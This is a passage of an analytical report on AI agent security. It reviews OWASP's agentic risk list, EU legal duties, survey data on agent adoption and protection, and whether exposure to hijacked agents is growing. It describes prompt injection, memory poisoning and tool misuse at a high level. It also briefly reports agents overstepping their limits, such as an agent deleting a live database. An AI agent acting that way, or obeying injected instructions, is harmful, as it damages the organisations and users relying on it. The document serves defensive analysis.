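| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acquires or passes on too much authority | Hypothetical: a coding agent's token leaks to a less trusted agent |
| 4. Supply-chain vulnerabilities | A tool or other component is malicious or tampered with | The attack through GitHub's MCP server |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent runs unsafe code | Auto-GPT, an early agent, ran a script that a web page told it to download |
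| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False information affects later tasks | An attack on Gemini's memory |
| 7. Insecure communication between agents | An attacker forges or alters messages | Hypothetical: a fake agent joins a group |
| 8. Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents | Hypothetical: a false alarm makes security agents shut down a network |
| 9. Exploitation of human trust | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounds sure | Hypothetical: a clerk approves a fraudulent payment |
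| 10. Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose | An agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database |

The entries overlap. The Amazon Q attack is listed under tool misuse, but the attacker got in through an over-privileged token and an official release, so it would fit the third and fourth entries equally well. The Replit case was an accident, not an attack. The examples for four of the ten risks are hypothetical.

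According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 people worked on the list over more than a year, and a review board included representatives of NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Sotiropoulos adds that the public consultation included organisations such as Airbus, JPMorgan and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Companies that sell protection for agents also contributed. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which has presented demonstrations at Black Hat, sat on the review board. Such companies know the attacks well but benefit if customers consider the risks serious.

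The ranking rests on expert judgement informed by known incidents. OWASP later tested a related list, on language model applications in general, against a much larger set of incidents. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. Practitioners again ranked prompt injection first, although it accounted for relatively few recorded incidents (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). In OWASP's announcement (2026), Bargury said that expert rankings and incident records matched most closely on "excessive agency", or giving a system more power than it needs, which came third.

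Because of that disagreement over prompt injection, a risk's position on the list is weak evidence of how often it causes harm. The practitioners may still be right, since vulnerability databases mostly record flaws that somebody found and reported.

### What the law requires in the EU

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility by role. If the pump manufacturer buys its assistant, one company developed the model, a second company (or sometimes the same one) built the agent, and the manufacturer is the deployer. Since August 2025, the developer of a general-purpose model has had to document it for companies that build on it, and developers of the most capable models have also had to assess serious risks and protect the model against theft and tampering.

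Most of the Act's duties for builders and deployers apply only to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. An assistant that answers questions about deliveries would not normally count as high-risk, but it could if the company used it to rank applicants. The builder of a high-risk system has to make it resistant to outsiders who try to alter its behaviour, which covers prompt injection. The deployer has to follow the builder's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use has both sets of duties.

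The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. Whether the duties already bind a deployer depends on the outcome of that proposal.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU and places duties mainly on manufacturers. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. From 11 December 2027 they must also design products securely and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period. A company that only uses an agent has no such duties, though it should benefit from them. Services that run entirely on a vendor's servers often fall outside the Act.

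Data protection law, in force since 2018, affects the most deployers. The pump manufacturer decides how to use its customers' personal data, so it has to take security measures appropriate to the risk, whoever built the agent. If a hijacked assistant sent customers' emails to a stranger, the manufacturer would normally have 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify the authorities. Leaking a discount sheet that lists only companies would probably not trigger that duty. The law does not mention agents or specify any of the defences, so a regulator would have to decide after a breach whether the company's precautions were adequate.

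### Six shared measures

The joint guidance and OWASP's material overlap on six measures, although OWASP is less definite about two of them. The last column gives a test an auditor could apply.

| Measure | Joint guidance | OWASP | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of agents | A registry, compared regularly with the agents actually running | Registries exist but are immature | Look for running agents that are not in the registry |
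| Separate identities | Each agent has its own keys or certificates | Credentials tied to one workflow | Look for agents that share an account |
| Least privilege | The minimum access for the task | Strict limits on each tool | List what the agent can open and change |
| Vetted components | An approved list of tools and versions | Signed components, fixed versions and sandboxes for outside tools | Compare installed components with the list |
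| Logs | Tool use and privilege changes, in logs the agent cannot alter | Records of every action and its origin | Reconstruct a past task from the logs |
| A way to stop an agent | Interruption during a task, and a halt when the agent is uncertain | Rate limits and separation between agents | Time a practice shutdown |

NIST's identity project deals with the second measure in most depth, and its interest in tracing actions overlaps with the fifth.

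The documents differ most on whether an organisation should deploy an agent at all. The joint guidance tells organisations to keep agents away from sensitive work for now, while OWASP assumes in its list that they have already deployed agents and ranks what could go wrong. Sotiropoulos sorts agents by the complexity of their risks, and puts Microsoft 365 Copilot on the lowest level because its dangers are "limited to manipulation and data leaks". But the joint guidance excludes sensitive tasks to prevent such leaks, and EchoLeak, OWASP's first example, was a leak from Copilot.

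The joint guidance is also much longer, with more than 100 recommended practices, and does not rank them. Its sections are labelled for developers, vendors or operators, which helps a deployer skip advice on training models. But a small company would still have trouble deciding what to do first.

An auditor could use any of these documents to check whether a measure exists, but not whether it is good enough. The joint guidance sets no period for keeping logs and no time limit for stopping an agent. Least privilege is even harder to judge, because it depends on how the company describes the task. Access to the discount sheet is excessive if the assistant's task is to answer delivery questions, but the company could argue that it is necessary if the task is to handle the manager's correspondence. Either description could pass an audit.

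Organisations have no obvious way to test whether they have met some of the recommendations. One is to make sure an agent correctly interprets intent before it acts, which nobody knows how to guarantee. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners admit that current evaluation methods can leave gaps that make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible".

More specific standards may come from NIST's overlays or from the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help enforce rules while an agent runs. Its developers donated it to OWASP in 2026. Until such standards exist, a company that wants a meaningful audit has to set its own limits in advance, such as which files each agent may open and how quickly staff must be able to shut it down.

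## Whether deployment is outpacing security

Security companies often warn that organisations deploy AI agents faster than they learn to protect them. The argument has four premises:

1. Organisations are rapidly giving agents access to sensitive data and consequential actions.
2. Outsiders can hijack those agents at an affordable cost.
3. Many deployments lack measures that would contain a hijacked agent.
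4. Such measures spread more slowly than deployments.

The conclusion is that exposure is growing. Exposure here means the number of agents that could do serious harm if an outsider hijacked them.

The second premise has strong support. Participants in public competitions have hijacked every model they attacked, although the newest models resist most single attempts. NVIDIA's researchers could scan an agent for exploitable tools for less than a cent. The other premises depend largely on surveys, many of them by companies that sell protection for agents.

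### How many organisations use agents

The best adoption figures come from the US government, which regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, the share using AI stayed between 17 and 20 per cent, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, it was just over 21 per cent, according to a government working paper cited by TechInformed (2026).

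Estimates of AI adoption depend on what is counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in the winter, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. The weighted figure is higher because large firms use AI more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals in which about 41 per cent used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them probably use a chatbot that their employer would not report as part of its business.

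These figures cover AI in general and do not separate agents from chatbots. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from about 117,000 businesses and found that workers mostly used generative AI for writing and editing (85 per cent), finding information (50 per cent) and analysing documents (47 per cent). None of these tasks requires an agent, so the share of American businesses with an agent in daily use is probably well below 21 per cent. Manufacturers such as the sales manager's employer lag behind other sectors. Only about a tenth of the businesses in the sample responded, so the estimates could be off if AI users were more willing or less willing than others to answer.

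Surveys specifically about agents give much higher figures, but most of them cover large companies, and many count plans and trials. Cisco (2025), which sells networking and security products, surveyed 8,000 senior leaders at organisations with more than 500 employees for its AI Readiness Index. Shadow AI Watch summarises surveys by the software companies Zapier and Gravitee, and Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) gives more of Gravitee's results. The security company NeuralTrust published a separate report with almost the same title as Gravitee's, *The State of AI Agent Security 2026*. Cisco also surveyed companies about their networks for *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026). Turner's *Only 6% of CISOs Have Deployed Agentic AI in Security Operations* (2026) reports on a survey of 650 security chiefs by Cisco's subsidiary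 Splunk.

| Stage | Share (per cent) | Respondents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to deploy agents within a year | 83 | 8,000 leaders at larger organisations | Cisco |
| Using or testing agents | 72 | 525 US enterprise leaders | Zapier, in Shadow AI Watch |
| Testing agents or running them in production | 80.9 | 919 managers and technical staff | Gravitee, in Intelligibberish |
| In production | 51 | Organisations in a survey on network operations | Cisco |
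| Deployed for software engineering | 40 | The same 8,000 leaders | Cisco |
| In use for internal work | 19 | 164 respondents | NeuralTrust, in *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* |
| Deployed in security operations | 6 | 650 security chiefs | Splunk, in Turner |
| In use with customers | 4 | 164 respondents | NeuralTrust, in *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* |

Even the figures for agents already in use range from 4 to 51 per cent, partly because they cover different tasks, but also because people mean different things by "agent". Only 6 per cent of security chiefs surveyed by Splunk had deployed agents in security operations, while more than half of the organisations in a study by IBM (2026) reported using agents to detect and contain threats. The two groups probably had different kinds of software in mind.

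Plans are a weak guide to deployment, though they have become more reliable. According to TechInformed, American businesses in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14 per cent. By the end of 2025 their forecasts were almost exactly right. These forecasts covered AI in general, so they only modestly support Cisco's 83 per cent figure.

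### What agents can reach, and how fast use is growing

Adoption matters to security because most products are built to give agents broad access to valuable resources. Adversa AI, a security company, reviewed 100 agents and judged that 98 per cent have all three elements of the lethal trifecta.

Organisations seem more cautious about what agents may do unsupervised. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 53 per cent of respondents let agents handle low-risk tasks alone but had a person review riskier actions. Another 24 per cent involved a person in most tasks, and 13 per cent reported fully autonomous agents. If the answers are accurate, the sales manager's assistant is typical in showing her a preview before it sends a message.

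AI use is growing fast. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that 45 per cent of employees regularly used AI on their work devices, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. The company's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes this as unapproved use, but the report's figure also includes approved use. According to Allen, the official adoption rate for businesses rose by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, but later figures are not comparable because the method changed.

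There is less evidence of rapid deployment for agents, and it relies on forecasts. In another survey from the Cloud Security Alliance, 58 per cent of organisations estimated that they had between 1 and 100 agents. Over 70 per cent expected to be managing dozens to hundreds within a year, and 31 per cent expected between 101 and 500. According to the alliance, respondents were confused about what an autonomous agent is. Deployment is probably rapid, especially for coding agents, but these sources are not enough to estimate a reliable growth rate.

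### Where the readiness figures come from

Cisco (2026), in a blog post for its *State of AI Security 2026* report, says that 83 per cent of organisations planned to deploy agents but only 29 per cent were ready to do so securely. These widely quoted figures appear to come from Cisco's AI Readiness Index of the previous October. According to Cisco's summary of the index, however, the 29 per cent was the share of organisations that considered themselves "fully equipped to detect or prevent AI-specific threats". The share fully equipped to control and secure agents was 31 per cent.

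That slip hardly changes the result, but the comparison is weak. A company with sensible precautions might hesitate to call itself "fully equipped". It also doesn't need to be ready today for an agent it plans to deploy next year. To test the premise, one would have to know how many companies already running agents could contain a hijacked one.

A widely quoted survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, found that 82 per cent of executives were confident that their policies protected them against unauthorised actions by agents, but only 14.4 per cent reported full security or IT approval for agents going live. Approval is a poor measure of how well an agent is contained, because a security team can approve an assistant that inherits every permission its user has, and a developer can run an unapproved agent in a well-isolated sandbox. Still, the low figure suggests that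 in many companies nobody responsible for security has checked what every agent can access.

Gravitee also claims, based on its survey, that 88 per cent of firms have had a security incident with an agent. The figure covers both confirmed and suspected incidents, including data privacy incidents. Gravitee's announcement, carried by CIO Dive (2026), gives examples such as agents that acted on outdated information or deleted databases without permission. Because the figure includes accidents like these, it doesn't show how many firms have had an agent hijacked.

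Companies with a commercial interest in the subject often sponsor the Cloud Security Alliance's surveys. Strata, an identity-management company, commissioned *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), in which only 18 per cent of respondents were highly confident that their identity systems could manage agents. Zenity funded *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents*, a survey of 445 IT and security professionals, and helped write its questions.

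The alliance's survey on autonomy comes closest to measuring containment. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38 per cent of organisations require human approval, 24 per cent require a log entry and 11 per cent block the action automatically. A log entry doesn't stop the action. Human approval can, but in Anthropic's experiment most professional testers approved an obviously dangerous command. An attacker may also be able to do harm without the hijacked agent exceeding its scope, by using permissions it already has.

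News reports can misattribute survey results. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) credits the Cloud Security Alliance with a survey in which 92 per cent of security professionals were worried about agents. The alliance had only republished the result from *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) by Darktrace, which sells security software. The headline finding of the alliance's own survey on autonomy was that 82 per cent of enterprises had agents they did not know about. This is easy to confuse with Gravitee's figure for confident executives, which is also 82 per cent.

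The sponsors of these surveys share an interest in alarming results, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. That doesn't mean organisations are better protected than the sponsors claim, because people also overrate their own security. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) reports that 90 per cent of executives were confident they could see which AI tools their organisation used, while 52 per cent of employees admitted using some without approval. Okta sells identity software, so it also gains from this comparison. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* describes a survey in which 92 per cent of respondents were confident that their governance could keep up with agents, and 65 per cent had seen an agent act outside its intended scope.

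Direct measurements are better evidence than these opinions. Scans of MCP servers and LiteLLM gateways, together with Anthropic's data on how often users skip permission checks, show that thousands of real systems lack basic limits. They do not show what share of all deployments this represents, but they support the claim that many deployments could not contain a hijacked agent.

### The AIRQ review of 100 agents

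*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026), a review by Adversa AI, covers products rather than the organisations that use them. It uses public evidence to score 100 prominent agents of ten types on how easily an attacker could compromise them, how much damage would follow, and how good their defences are. It then sorts the agents into four groups.

| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
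|---|---|---|
| Large attack surface | 40 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Small attack surface | 16 per cent | 33 per cent |

By this scoring, 44 per cent of the agents are well defended and 56 per cent are not. Reports usually quote only the 11 per cent, as if the rest were insecure, but another third of the agents also have strong defences and offer attackers fewer ways in. The 11 per cent is the share of agents in one corner of a chart. It does not come from sending documents to agents, although Tech Times claimed in its headline that only 11 per cent of agents "survive a single hostile document".

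The claim that 83 per cent of defences cannot be verified also needs care, because a vendor may have a good sandbox and publish nothing about it. Neelou and colleagues gave credit for such defences, and only 17 per cent of the credit they assigned rests on public evidence. If some vendors exaggerate, the true share of agents that are well defended is below 44 per cent.

Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026) describes a review that the company led in the field where it works. The report calls the review independent, and some contributors and reviewers came from other organisations. Adversa AI published the weights behind its ratings, so critics can recalculate the scores. The choice of weights is still a judgement, and it partly determines findings such as the 2.6-fold reduction in remaining risk from sandboxing.

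The review adds information about defaults that the surveys lack. Neelou and colleagues found that the controls that would contain an agent tend to be switched off, optional or available only at extra cost. Coding agents and agents that operate a computer had the largest attack surfaces and the weakest defences. Customers can change the settings, which can alter a product's score considerably, but many probably don't. If so, the typical deployment is closer to the product as shipped.

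### What the breach reports cover

Hijacked agents are not among the key findings of Verizon's 2026 report, which analyses more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches in 145 countries. Those findings concern software flaws, ransomware, suppliers, deception by phone and text message, criminals' use of AI, and employees who paste company data into AI services. This suggests that hijacked agents were not yet a leading cause of breaches, but the data ends in November 2025 and so misses a year in which agents spread and attackers developed tools for hijacking them.

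IBM's report is more relevant but covers AI in general. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed people at 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), 21 per cent of them had a security incident involving an AI model or application, up from 13 per cent the year before. The most common causes were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins and badly configured cloud services, at 27 per cent each.

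Of the organisations with an AI-related breach, 92 per cent lacked proper access controls for AI, as IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports. That number means little without a comparison, because most organisations might lack them. Across the whole sample, 40 per cent had such controls. A rough calculation separates the two groups:

- 21 per cent of 602 is about 126 organisations with an AI-related breach, of which 8 per cent, or about 10, had proper controls.
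- 40 per cent of 602 is about 241 organisations with controls, which leaves about 231 among the other 476, or 49 per cent.

On these figures, organisations without an AI-related breach were about six times as likely to have access controls as those with one. However, the two questions may have used different standards for access controls. People whose AI system has just been breached are also likely to decide that they lacked proper controls.

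IBM's only figure directly about prompt injection is the average cost of incidents that involved it, which was $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches in the study. This suggests that some companies have suffered expensive injections that never became public, but it doesn't show how many. The figure would also include attacks on customer-service chatbots, not just agents. ComplexDiscovery points out that the costs are extrapolated, not added up from the companies' accounts.

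### Whether protection is spreading more slowly

Measuring whether deployment is outpacing security requires asking the same survey question in at least two different years. No published survey appears to have asked in successive years whether organisations could contain a hijacked agent. The closest repeated surveys cover AI in general, and they show opposite trends.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) supports an optimistic view. It is based on responses from 804 executives, academics and public officials from 92 countries, according to AB magazine (2026). IBM's breach studies, which ComplexDiscovery compared across two years, support a pessimistic view.

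| Measure | 2025 (per cent) | 2026 (per cent) | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A process to assess the security of AI tools before deployment | 37 | 64 | World Economic Forum |
| A finished policy on AI governance | 37 | 32 | IBM, in ComplexDiscovery |
| Strict approval for AI deployments | 45 | 38 | IBM, in ComplexDiscovery |
| AI governance technology | 39 | 33 | IBM, in ComplexDiscovery |
| A governance framework | 39 | 33 | IBM, in ComplexDiscovery |
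| Staff training on AI risks | 36 | 30 | IBM, in ComplexDiscovery |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34 | 29 | IBM, in ComplexDiscovery |
| Adversarial testing | 22 | 25 | IBM, in ComplexDiscovery |

Both surveys may be right, because they cover different populations. IBM's study included only organisations that had suffered a breach, so any companies that improved their security and avoided one would drop out of the sample, leaving the weaker ones. IBM's sample also changes every year and is not random, so a fall of five or six points is weak evidence of a real decline.

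The percentages may also be shares of different groups. IBM (2025) described the 34 per cent that ran regular audits as a share of organisations that already had a governance policy. ComplexDiscovery treats the 29 per cent for 2026 as a share of all breached organisations. If that is correct, the wider group accounts for part of the fall, and regular audits may even have become more common.

The World Economic Forum's near-doubling deserves some scepticism too, because it depends on what respondents count as "a process", which could be a short questionnaire for the vendor. The Forum reports that 40 per cent of organisations review their AI tools periodically and 24 per cent review them only once. A single review would miss a connector that turns malicious after installation, as postmark-mcp did. In a third series, from Darktrace, the share of organisations with a formal AI policy fell slightly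 to 37 per cent.

Hardly any of these measures would contain a hijacked agent. A policy document can't stop the sales manager's assistant from mailing out a file. Access controls could, but the only comparison over time covers organisations that had an AI-related breach, among which the share without proper controls fell from 97 to 92 per cent. Protection may be spreading more slowly than deployment, but the available data can't establish whether it is.

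The conclusion needs less than that premise, though. Let *N* be the number of deployed agents with dangerous access and *s* the share that their owners could contain if an outsider hijacked them. The number of unprotected agents is:

*N* × (1 − *s*)

This number can grow even while the protected share rises. Suppose containment improved as quickly as the World Economic Forum's measure, from 37 to 64 per cent in a year. The unprotected share would fall from 63 to 36 per cent. The number of unprotected agents would still grow if deployments increased by a factor of more than:

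0.63 ÷ 0.36 = 1.75

If deployments tripled, as regular use of AI by employees did in Verizon's data, there would be about 71 per cent more unprotected agents. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how fast agent deployment is growing or how fast protection is improving. But it shows that the number of unprotected agents could easily be growing even if a larger share of agents is protected. Anyone who thinks that number is not growing has to assume either that deployment is slow or that containment is improving very fast.

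In the survey reported by SecureWorld, 67.8 per cent of organisations had seen a security or governance review delay or stop a deployment, which is some evidence that caution slows adoption. Spending on security may also rise. IBM found that more than half of breached organisations planned to invest in AI security and governance tools, an 88 per cent increase on the previous year. Current spending seems small, since Arkose Labs, another seller of security products, puts agent risk at about 6 per cent of security budgets.

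European law will add less pressure than it might have, because the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment have been postponed to 2 December 2027. The European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery.

### Better models and few recorded attacks

A critic could argue that the danger isn't growing even though exposure is, because models have become much harder to hijack. The number of hijackings depends on how many agents there are, how often each one encounters an attack and how often an attack works. In Anthropic's coding test, the attack success rate per attempt fell more than twelvefold from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. If deployments tripled and everything else stayed the same, an improvement of that size would cut hijackings by about three-quarters.

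This seems to be the best objection to the argument, but its strength depends on the attacker. When an attacker could try 200 times in each scenario, the same change of model reduced the number of vulnerable scenarios by less than half. A threefold increase in deployments would more than cancel that reduction. Better models therefore help more against mass mailings than against an attacker who has picked a target. Many organisations also run cheaper models, and the smallest model in the GitHub replay followed the injected instructions in almost a fifth of the real attacks.

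Attacks per agent will probably rise too. As more companies connect assistants to payment systems and customer files, an email carrying a prompt injection becomes more likely to reach an agent worth hijacking, so criminals have more reason to send such emails.

The shortage of recorded attacks partly supports the critic. It suggests that losses from stolen money are modest so far, but it is less reassuring about stolen data. Only 26 per cent of organisations in Arkose Labs' survey were very confident that they could prove an agent's involvement in a security or fraud incident. Neelou and colleagues similarly advise buyers to treat a product's clean record as a sign that nobody has examined it closely. That advice is reasonable for products that outsiders have barely tested, but it goes too far if it means that no record could ever count in a product's favour.

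Even if there have been few attacks so far, exposure could still be growing, because each newly deployed agent gives attackers another possible target.

### Whether earlier technologies are a reassuring precedent

One view is that agents are going through a familiar phase in which adoption comes first and protection follows. Companies put websites online and moved their data to the cloud long before they knew how to secure either, and most of them survived. The threats changed along the way. According to IBM's breach studies, lost or stolen devices caused 45 per cent of breaches in 2005, and hacked systems only 10 per cent. In 2015 the studies had no category for badly configured cloud services, which were a leading target ten years later. The average breach now costs nearly $5 million, the highest in the series, but a large company can usually absorb that, and few have concluded that they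 should have stayed offline.

Many years after companies moved to the cloud, basic security gaps persist. Verizon found that only 23 per cent of organisations' outside suppliers had fully fixed missing or weak multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) on their cloud accounts. Half of the problems with weak passwords and wrong permissions were still open after almost eight months. Organisations fully repaired 26 per cent of the software flaws that criminals were known to be exploiting, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, and the median time to do so rose from 32 to 43 days. Companies have tolerated these gaps more than they have closed them. Whether they can do the same with agents depends on whether a security failure involving agents would do about as much damage as one in the cloud.

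Neelou and colleagues estimate that 38 per cent of the products they reviewed can complete an irreversible action before any monitoring could plausibly react. This is a real problem, but it predates agents. A thief with a stolen cloud password can also run a script that copies a database in minutes. The same precautions help in both cases, such as limiting how much money or data can leave within an hour.

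The breadth of an agent's access is a bigger difference. A badly configured storage folder exposes its contents, while a hijacked office assistant can search everything its user can open, identify the valuable files and then act in several systems under the user's name. Still, companies chose to give agents that access, and they can remove some of it without a technical breakthrough.

Prompt injection has no complete fix like the one that made SQL injection rare, so the spread of good practice will not have the same effect. But businesses already bear losses from fraudulent email and carelessly configured cloud services, which also have no complete fix. A permanent weakness can be tolerable if failures are limited in size and do not all happen at once.

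That last condition may not hold for agents. People who receive a fraudulent email differ in how gullible, busy or suspicious they are, but thousands of companies rent the same few models, so wording that hijacks one copy has a good chance of hijacking the others. This concentration also helps defenders, since Microsoft could repair EchoLeak for every customer on its own servers, though it would have to learn of an attack first. The pump manufacturer could probably survive the theft of its discount sheet, as it would an ordinary breach. Simultaneous theft from every company with the same assistant would be closer to the computer worms that spread through flaws in common software, and past cloud breaches are a poor guide to what that would cost.
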